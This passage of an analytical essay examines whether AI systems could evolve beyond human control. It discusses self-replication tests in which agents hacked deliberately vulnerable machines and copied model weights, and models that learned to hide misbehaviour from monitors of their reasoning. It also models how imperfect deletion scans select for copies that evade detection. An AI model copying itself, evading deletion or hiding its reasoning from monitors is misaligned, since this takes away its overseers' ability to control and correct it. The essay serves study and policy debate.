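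Both sides can be right, since a seed may spread because of what people believe about it and still harm them. But if people choose whether to copy it based on those beliefs, they are doing part of the selecting, and by Blackmore's definition the seed is an ordinary meme that spreads with a computer's help.

*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, tries to derive predictions from the comparison. It argues that the replicator is the pattern of information, while the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might therefore be sincerely kind even if the pattern that produces it harms people as it spreads.

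In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time spreads less if it does too much damage. The essay applies this to personas. Those that depend on a long private relationship with a user should become fairly harmless, while those that get users to post a lot online could do more damage. A persona that spreads only by getting text into training data could do the most, because it no longer needs the user once the text is online.

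If this is right, distinct types of persona should emerge, each suited to its own way of spreading. The author wrote that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. Testing this would require a proper count of the different types over time, which Lopez's post doesn't provide. The author admits that there may be too few rounds of copying for types to diverge, and that AI companies can change the conditions whenever they update or withdraw a model.

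### Viruses and agents that copy themselves

Computer viruses and worms copy themselves without anyone's permission. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that he meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It kept reinfecting computers that already had it, until thousands of them slowed down or stopped working. Morris lost control of the worm within hours, but it didn't evolve, because its copies were all the same.

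People write most new versions of computer viruses. When antivirus companies learn to recognise a virus, its programmers change it and release it again, and other programmers copy techniques that work. Some viruses change automatically each time they copy themselves, but usually only in appearance. They use a routine written by a programmer to encrypt each copy differently and avoid detection, while the underlying program stays the same.

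Accidental changes rarely help, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, as Ray noted when he designed Tierra. But in the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes damaged a virus while copying it from one document to another, and some of the damaged versions could still spread. This produced heritable variation that nobody had chosen. To establish natural selection, someone would also have to show that the damage made some versions spread faster than others.

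Some computer viruses make money for the criminals who designed them, at their victims' expense. An abandoned worm that keeps spreading may benefit no one, but it is still doing what its author wanted if he only wanted it to spread.

AI agents might eventually combine a virus's ability to copy itself with a language model's ability to write working code. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how close they are to copying themselves. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. The researchers tested five leading models on its 86 tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, but that the models could do many of the parts and were improving quickly.

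Models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute had no evidence at that point that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously. RepliBench tests the separate skills in a sealed environment, often with simulated versions of real services, so a model could pass many of the tasks and still be unable to replicate itself from start to finish in the real world.

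In May 2026 the research group Palisade published a test that covered more of the copying process at once. AI agents had to break into a series of computers and start working copies of themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from about 6 per cent to 81 per cent in a year. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks people may soon be unable to shut down an AI system that copies itself to thousands of computers.

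But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the computers in the test were deliberately vulnerable. The experts it consulted worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less alarming.

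The test also differs from reproduction because the "offspring" of commercial models such as Claude was a different model from its parent. These models can't normally read their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen, a freely available model. Qwen could then make only exact copies of itself.

Exact copying could still be dangerous, as the Morris worm was. But to evolve, a model would also have to change its descendants in ways that they pass on. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights and then train each copy on a slightly altered body of text. Each copy would inherit that text and alter it in turn. He hasn't tested this. He also thinks a large current model would have difficulty spreading secretly because it needs so much computing power, although better hardware and software may change that.

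### Which of them evolve without human choice?

| Product | What gets copied | Where changes come from | What decides which versions spread | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | The post, or its style | Mostly human writers | A ranking program that predicts users' reactions | The platform, and writers who provoke reactions |
| Open AI models | The weights | Developers who adapt them | Developers' choices and popularity rankings | Developers and users, and the original maker in part |
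| Chatbot personas | Prompts and descriptions | Users and chatbots together | Users, moderators and how models respond | Some users, while others come to harm |
| Viruses and worms | The program | Mostly their authors | Whether copies find vulnerable computers and avoid detection | Often their authors |
| Self-copying agents, in tests | Usually another model's weights | Almost nothing, since the copies are exact | Researchers, who set up the test | Researchers, who learn what agents can do |

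None of these examples clearly meets all of Lewontin's conditions without human choice. The damaged Word viruses probably came closest. People write social media posts and provide the reactions to them, even though a program does the ranking. People also decide whether to make most copies of open models and personas. Self-copying agents need the least human help once started, but so far they have had no variation to pass on.

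However, other people can take a product in a direction its maker didn't intend. Google didn't choose to drop its terms from Gemma's descendants, and OpenAI presumably didn't want its chatbot to start a quasi-religion. The makers did lose control in these cases, but not in the way Blackmore predicts, because what spreads still depends on what people want.

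## If copying slips out of human hands, can selfish evolution be stopped?

An AI agent that copied itself and altered its copies could evolve without anyone choosing which versions spread. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that this may soon happen. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

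They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, variants copy themselves in an open environment, and selection arises from that environment. They expect this feral evolution to produce cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that feral evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. For example, Müller and his colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that researchers still set the machine's tests. He repeated his criticism in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller and his colleagues replied in July 2026.

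### Why AI might evolve faster than animals

An AI agent can store what it has learned in notes or weights that get copied too, so its copies could inherit that learning, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which summarises the *PNAS* paper, AI systems could also improve by design instead of by lucky mutation.

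Self-copying programs could also borrow ready-made code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. A language model might work out what it needs to survive, find code that provides it on the internet and add that code to its copies.

Müller and his colleagues therefore think the danger could come well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants do.

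The rabies virus manipulates its hosts without intelligence, but it evolved this ability over a long history of infecting animals. A newly escaped AI system would have no such history, although borrowed code might partly make up for that. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also reports the stronger claim that any efficient self-copying system will sooner or later take resources people need to survive. This would be true only if nothing else stopped the system's growth first.

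### Why imperfect control favours evasion

The argument that such a system would be hard to contain has five steps:

1. People try to get rid of an escaped program, for example by scanning computers and deleting every copy they find.
2. The copies differ, and some are harder to find than others.
3. Each scan therefore removes a larger share of the ordinary copies than of the elusive ones.
4. The survivors copy themselves, and their descendants inherit whatever made them elusive.
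5. The next scan faces a population that is better at evading it.

Boudry quotes Müller and his colleagues, who conclude that any control "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control". They compare this to antibiotics, which kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a million ordinary copies of a program have escaped, along with ten copies of a rare variant. Each scan removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 50 per cent of the variant. Four copies of each survivor then replace it.

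| Scans so far | Ordinary copies | Copies of the variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 64 | 80 | 56% |
| 4 | 3 | 160 | 98% |
| 5 | 0 | 320 | 100% |

The control cuts the number of escaped programs from a million to 144 in three rounds. But the variant doubles every round, and after 17 rounds there are more escaped programs than at the start, all of them hard to find.

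Control can work without being perfect. If each survivor left an average of 1.5 copies instead of four, the variant's share would still grow just as fast, but its numbers would shrink by a quarter each round. After nine rounds, less than one copy would remain on average. To eliminate a population, people have to remove even its most elusive variant faster than it can replace its losses. When each survivor leaves four copies, this means removing more than 75 per cent of the variant each round.

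The variant also has to exist. If one copy in 100,000 mutates into it, a million copies will contain about ten, but a thousand copies have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. Even then, a single variant in the example would die out slightly more than half the time, because a scan might delete it or its first few descendants. People therefore have a much better chance of stopping it if they act early, while there are few copies. This advantage would be smaller against an agent that could design a way to evade the scan, since it wouldn't need a large population to produce the right mutation by chance.

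*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that farmers can also slow or even halt the spread of resistance to a pesticide by using it to contain pests rather than eradicate them, because the ordinary pests that survive compete with the resistant ones. The same approach might work for escaped programs if they all competed for the same computers. But the ordinary programs would go on producing mutants, and few people would want to leave thousands of them running.

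### Is domestication a false reassurance?

The three researchers also think Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals is too comforting because it assumes central control over copying. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them cheaply, and many hobbyists, customers and competitors influence which versions spread.

Boudry answers that this is how people domesticated most plants and animals. Thousands of medieval farmers each chose their own seed, often without thinking about it. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dog breeders have produced many kinds of dog. He is right that selection by many people is still breeding, but a model that other people breed for their own purposes may not serve its designer's.

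The researchers next object that those purposes can differ. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to slip past filters. Boudry accepts this, but says the harm would come from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. The researchers ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into finding poodles cute. The cannabis plant evolved for its own benefit only in the trivial sense, since the breeders got what they wanted.

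However, breeding could prepare a program to survive without human control. One that criminals breed to avoid detection will still be good at it if they lose control of the program. A commenter on Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors, and are less hostile to people than wolves. By the same reasoning, an escaped program bred for obedience should start out less dangerous than one bred for theft.

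### Selecting for intelligence

The most serious objection to the domestication view is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Breeding cows for milk and sheep for wool did not affect farmers' ability to control them. Müller and his colleagues fear that breeders who keep selecting for intelligence will eventually lose control.

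Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and uses the internet has many more ways to escape its makers' control. Greater intelligence might also make such an agent harder to control even if it had no desire to dominate, for example if it found a shortcut its makers hadn't thought to forbid.

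*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection for one trait can change another. The researchers created populations of 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

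Over ten runs, the average number of tokens per answer fell from 309 to 160, and one late set of instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory". At 309 tokens, an agent loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while at 160 it survives until the seventeenth. Accuracy also fell, from 37 to 10 per cent, because the model is better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps. A wrong answer earned no more than a right one, and the agents never learned how the market worked.

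In another market, the researchers charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When they replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, an increase that may be due to chance. The rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse in the first market.

The experiment makes the researchers' worry more plausible, but it doesn't show that intelligence and controllability are linked in the way they fear. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were correlated. The market with fines suggests a remedy, since selection preserved accuracy once mistakes led to bankruptcy. Developers could similarly reject any model that is hard to control, if they can identify which models are.

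Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that selfish evolution can be stopped. They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour alone, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses. A thousand tests would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time, yet a million uses would lead to about a hundred disasters. This argument doesn't depend on the system having evolved, so it applies equally to systems that people design by hand.

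### Does it matter where deception comes from?

The researchers also say that AI systems already deceive people, and that hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only in particular circumstances, can survive safety training. Boudry doubts that this is real deception. Language models learn from stories by and about people, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will continue it. As with selfishness, he says, evolution would be responsible only if deceptive systems had out-reproduced honest ones over many generations. He thinks the opposite is happening, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving people.

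Retraining helps only if it removes the deception, not just its signs. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. A system that had learned to deceive people in training might use deception to gain the means to copy itself with variation, and feral evolution could start from there. This is a reasonable answer, but it means something other than evolution would have caused the escape, so anyone who thinks the escape is inevitable would need a separate argument for that.

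### How much should uncertainty count?

The researchers also cite tests in which AI agents copied themselves, though they acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. They had warned in their paper of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long been adapting to its hosts, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood the comparison. They meant that scientists already knew how a new virus might reach people, and that stricter rules could have made that less likely.

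They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since some experts think society could collapse. Boudry is open to regulation but thinks this appeal weakens their case. Because the principle can justify precautions even against an unlikely disaster, appealing to it is no evidence that the disaster is likely.

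### An arms race without a winner?

Boudry accepts that AI systems will probably escape and reproduce in the wild at some point, by accident or because someone releases them, and that it would be very hard to get rid of them all. But he expects an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep adapting and neither side wins for good.

His main evidence is computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage at first, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer. This has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

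The comparison has serious limits, because people write most new viruses. The long stalemate has mostly been between human programmers, so we can learn little from it about software that improves by itself. A virus also can't study a new defence and write code to get around it.

A population of agents that could generate and test their own variants might adapt much faster. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ordinary selection can take arbitrarily long if the best variants are rare at first, because they need time to spread. Agents that test their own variants avoid this delay, but testing more variants has diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number tested, so 1,000 variants give only about three times the gain that ten do. On hard problems, the gain never exceeds a fixed limit. Defenders can also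 use such agents.

Parasites are an imperfect comparison too, because they need their hosts. Lo and Zhao modelled how human and AI populations affect each other's growth. In their model, if AI systems need people to recover from failures, a decline in the human population also harms the AI systems. This reduces their influence and prevents them from wiping people out. If they can recover by themselves, this protection disappears, and a decline in the human population can lead to further decline.

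A permanent arms race would still be much better than a catastrophe. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* gives the example of HIV, which doctors can't cure but can keep under control for years. But even in Boudry's hopeful forecast, some products have escaped and are evolving to avoid deletion. Their designers' goals would survive only in the copies that people still control.

### Humans and AI as one unit

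The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI could also become so dependent on each other that they reproduce together. They compare this to the merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). People might supply the energy and have the children, while AI handled the information.

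In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey had already described how this might start. When people had children, they would copy the contents of their AI devices to the children's devices. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations led to more children, natural selection would act on the combination.

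Suppose children always receive a copy of their parents' AI system. A system that encourages people to have more children could then spread at the expense of one that makes them happier. It wouldn't be exploiting its users in the biological sense, because their genes would spread too. But the users might be less happy, and the company that made the system might not have intended this.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) warns that people might not end up in charge, and draws a comparison with the microbes that formed the first complex cells. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Blackmore made the same comparison in 2015. Rainey adds that having created AI would not protect people, because selection on the combination does not depend on which part came first. But Hochberg says such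 a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening.

There are good reasons to doubt that families and their AI will evolve this way soon. Human generations are long, and a company might replace everyone's AI system many times before a child grows up. If every family received the same update, most of the differences between their systems would disappear, and selection could act only on their personal data. Open Forum also cautions that current trends in AI resemble ordinary evolution as well as the great transitions of the past. Even if people and AI reproduced together, they wouldn't necessarily share a mind. Shi (2026) asks in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* what further organisation that would take.

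Businesses could change faster than families. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines and knowledge in an AI system that others could copy to start similar companies. Competition would favour the systems that produced the most successful offshoots, and these companies might keep only the employees who followed the system's instructions. The owners could profit while their employees lost control over their work.

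### Central control and open weights

Müller and his colleagues propose central human control over the reproduction of AI systems as the main safeguard. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say this control must be "absolute and complete". They also want developers to treat variants of models as genetic material, and to change what gets rewarded so that selection works against deception.

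*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators need something they can measure. It proposes checking whether a system can create new copies of itself, whether changes persist in its descendants, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as the internet or rented computers. Developers of powerful agents would have to keep records of each variant's ancestry, be able to revoke any variant, and prevent agents from renting computers or releasing themselves without supervision.

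Switching off an escaped system may be hard. *Embodied artificial evolution* recommends a kill switch for evolving machines that have to work outside a sealed laboratory, but notes that evolution may find solutions the designers never thought of. A variant with a broken switch would survive attempts to shut it down that way.

In Lo and Zhao's model, people who monitor how AI systems behave bear the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Selection favours people who leave the monitoring to others, so it can die out. This free-riding is a standard argument for funding such work through taxes or requiring companies to do it.

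Publishing a model's weights rules out complete central control. Once people have downloaded the weights, the model's developer can't recall them, count the copies or stop anyone from changing them. Even a ban on future releases would leave existing copies in circulation.

Less ambitious controls could still work alongside open models, because a person choosing to download a model is very different from a model copying itself without permission. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to unsupervised agents, and website owners could check the origin of any agent before giving it access. People with their own computers could evade these controls, which would therefore favour agents that could spread without cloud services. But as with the scans, the controls wouldn't have to be perfect if they kept every escaped variant from replacing the copies it lost.

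## Could designers' goals be copied exactly and hold their own in competition?

A scan can favour elusive programs only if some copies are harder to find than others. If every copy were identical, selection would have no differences to act on, and a program could multiply indefinitely without evolving. Living things can't copy themselves perfectly, but computers can come very close. The strongest case against Blackmore's inevitability claim is that computers could pass on a designer's goals exactly, and that programs with those goals could compete with programs that do nothing but spread.

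### Machines that copy themselves without evolving

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines the size of molecules, Eric Drexler argued that engineers could build replicators that don't evolve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes several ways to do this. One is to build a checksum, a short number calculated from a whole file, into the copying program. The machine recalculates the number before making a copy, and stops or destroys itself if the result has changed. A 32-bit checksum would miss only about one random change in four billion. Freitas and Merkle would also prevent replicators from exchanging instructions or combining those of two parents.

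Another protection is brittleness, which Drexler had noted in mechanical designs, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The book quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explains that living things tolerate small changes because they evolved through them. Engineers make large leaps between designs, so random damage will probably break an engineered machine before it produces a different one that works.

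Freitas and Merkle don't expect this protection in replicators produced by evolutionary algorithms. Language models probably lack it too, because training improves them through many small adjustments. They also keep working after compression slightly changes most of their weights. Designers of language models therefore have to rely on accurate copying.

### Correcting errors by majority vote

A checksum detects an error, while spare copies let a computer repair it. Suppose a computer stores each bit of a program (a one or a zero) three times, and each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. At the check, the computer compares the three and goes with the majority. It gets the bit wrong only if at least two of them have flipped:

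**3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003**

The first term covers the three ways exactly two can flip, and the second covers all three flipping. The error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, and adding more copies reduces it much further.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected errors in a file of a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
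| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.000035 |

The computer also has to check the copies regularly. If it repairs all three after every round, a bit has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong after 1,000 rounds. If it waits until the end, each copy of the bit has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, and the majority has about a 40 per cent chance.

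These figures assume the copies fail independently. If a faulty update changes the same bit in every copy once in every 100,000 checks, adding more copies can't bring the error rate below 1 in 100,000.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss such methods in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from the research group Forethought. They point out that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few applications need this kind of voting, and that more efficient codes need less storage. A computer can also correct errors in its calculations by doing each part several times on different hardware. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a billion increases the repetitions by about half. Storing copies in different parts of the world keeps a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

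### Can a goal last for a million years?

Finnveden and his co-authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that, if AGI is built, an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

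Written rules can't cover every situation that might arise over such a period. The institution could instead store its goals as one or more digital minds that had learned in detail what its founders wanted. Faced with a new dilemma, it would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a decision. It could also brief several copies in different ways, to check that the answer didn't depend on how the case was presented.

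However, an AI system that has been copied perfectly may still change its behaviour. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change what it tries to achieve. If its goals were separate from its other knowledge, it could learn new things without changing them. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of our thinking, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems may be similar. They are less confident about preventing this drift than about storing information.

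Shao and colleagues' programming agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after learning from its own work. Freitas and Merkle describe a mechanical version of the same problem, in which a faulty robot arm tends to build other arms with the same fault even though the blueprint hasn't changed.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a state that has passed thorough tests, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Resetting the programming agent would presumably restore its refusals, but it would also erase what it had learned about software repair. Voting could also help. If learning changed the goals of one system in twenty at random, a majority of three would go wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a misleading argument that persuaded one copy would be likely to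 persuade the others.

Even if all this worked, it wouldn't refute Blackmore, because the goals also have to survive competition. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Its AI systems don't have to perform as well as selfish ones, because it can stop anyone from using those.

### Growing as fast as a selfish rival

Shulman had considered competition in 2012, using the example of two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at the same time by sending out probes that build copies of themselves. One wants to fill the universe with happy people, while the other cares only about expanding. Shulman argued that the first would expand almost as fast as the second, because it could put off creating happy people until it had claimed all the territory within reach.

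In the meantime, its probes would only need an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman estimated that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. When the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, these probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the chance differences in the distances between stars.

The argument requires limited territory, because in endless space even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman thinks territory is limited, since the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The instruction must also survive repeated copying, which error correction could ensure, and settlers must be able to defend what they have claimed. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about wasteful races to colonise space, accepted that waiting could work but said it would take great foresight and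 self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

The size of the handicap matters just as much for software. Suppose a useful program and a selfish one start in equal numbers, and the useful one makes slightly fewer copies of itself per round because it uses some of its resources to serve people.

| Reduction in copies per round | Useful program's share after 100 rounds | Share after 1,000 rounds |
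|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost nothing |
| 1% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 27% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |

Shulman's civilisation keeps its handicap tiny by postponing what it values, but most products can't do this. A navigation program, for example, has to give people directions when they need them, so it must spend resources on its users in every round. While people control the copying, this service can also lead them to make more copies of the program. Without such rewards, a program with even a 1 per cent handicap will lose if the competition lasts long enough.

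### Stealing the rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends this reasoning to a world in which some AI systems work for people and others pursue goals of their own. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in board games where an extra move can never hurt. If there were such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use it to win.

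Christiano assumes that people can copy whatever an AI system with its own goals might do to gain influence, provided they have similar resources. A selfish system might invest its money, build more computers or design a better successor, and an equally capable system working for people could do the same. If people started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could therefore expect to keep roughly that share of influence over the future. They could decide later how to use that influence, as Shulman's civilisation does.

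People need to have, and use, AI systems that are as capable as the selfish ones and willing to work for people. In the discussion of his post, Christiano worried that some people would hand resources to a system that didn't share their goals because doing so seemed wise at the time. He also conceded that selfish systems might gain a one-off advantage if they cared more about the distant future than people do.

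The computer engineer Wei Dai saw a more basic conflict. An assistant that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. It may have to pass up a strategy that a selfish rival can follow, because the strategy is too complicated for the user to understand. Christiano answered that people wouldn't have to approve every step. They could ask for something broad, such as making money while leaving them in control of it.

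This answer avoids the delay of constant supervision, but it requires the assistant to apply the right meaning of "in control" in situations its user may not understand. If the assistant has learned a slightly different meaning, it could gain a great deal of influence and pass little of it on to the user.

### Exact copies of the wrong goal

Error correction preserves mistakes along with everything else. If a company forgot to include the deletion warning in its photograph program, every exact copy would lack it. GenProg passed its tests with an empty list, and storing seven copies of those tests would only have preserved the loophole. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a criminal who found a way to misuse one could misuse them all.

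A program that never changes may also fall behind. Suppose it leaves three copies per round, while a mutating rival starts at two but improves that rate by 1 per cent each round. The rival copies itself faster after about 40 rounds and outnumbers the fixed program after 83, if the two start in equal numbers.

Merkle, in Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, explains when such rigidity is a disadvantage. Bacteria face a hostile world, so the ability to adapt is worth almost any sacrifice. In a factory that supplies every part, a simple, inflexible machine does better because it doesn't waste energy on abilities it never needs. A company's own servers are more like the factory, while the open internet is more like the bacteria's world. Freitas and Merkle also expect that hardware able to evolve would gain new abilities faster than centrally designed hardware, which they call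 a temptation.

But a program can improve without its copies ever mutating, because software companies can write a new version, test it and distribute exact copies. In some of Hintze's populations, the lineages that switched off mutation took over. A program that is copied exactly therefore loses only if its rivals find improvements faster than its designers do. Designers with good AI systems of their own might well keep up.

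Updating a product's skills without disturbing its goals is harder. In a conventional program, an engineer can keep the rule about deletion warnings in one file and rewrite the others. A language model stores its skills and goals in the same weights, so further training on one can affect the other. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator less safe the more it can learn from its surroundings and pass on to its offspring. These abilities help make AI agents useful, so a developer who strictly avoided them might have little to sell.

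### When only coordination would help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much gloomier account of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy and redesign themselves. Humour, love and play take time that a mind could use to work or make more copies. If these traits no longer help minds compete, minds without them will gradually take over. In one of his scenarios, minds hand over one task after another to standard software modules until no one is left who experiences anything, though the economy keeps growing.

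Bostrom thinks that evolution's record of starting with simple replicators and eventually producing people is weak evidence that it tends to have good results. Even if intelligent life hardly ever evolved, everyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had.

Bostrom argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such a future. The policy would have to change which minds reproduce most, so that the traits people value were no longer a handicap. A single careful company couldn't do this, because its rivals would go on multiplying.

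Bostrom's conclusion depends on how large the handicap is. If minds could postpone the things they value with as little loss as Shulman's civilisation does, they might be able to compete without worldwide coordination. Bostrom's examples are harder to postpone, because a mind that gives up its sense of humour to save resources may not want it back later. Shulman's instruction avoids this problem only if it stays intact while the probes learn everything they have to learn on the way.

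Some of these disagreements are technical. Engineers can already copy files almost perfectly, but nobody has shown how to state a complicated goal without loopholes, or how to guarantee that a system will keep its goal as it learns. The size of the competitive handicap from serving people is also partly a technical question, because better engineering can reduce it.

Other premises are about power, which no improvement in copying could provide. In Christiano's argument, people keep their share of influence only if it is large to begin with. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires an institution that no one can overthrow, and Bostrom's requires an authority or agreement that can control reproduction everywhere.

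Power can make up for some technical weaknesses. A developer with no serious rivals could accept a 10 per cent handicap and spend years testing each system, while one in a crowded market might not survive a handicap of 1 per cent. But power can't correct a badly chosen goal, and error correction would make the mistake last longer. Finnveden and colleagues note that some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and a goal that never drifted could make that possible.
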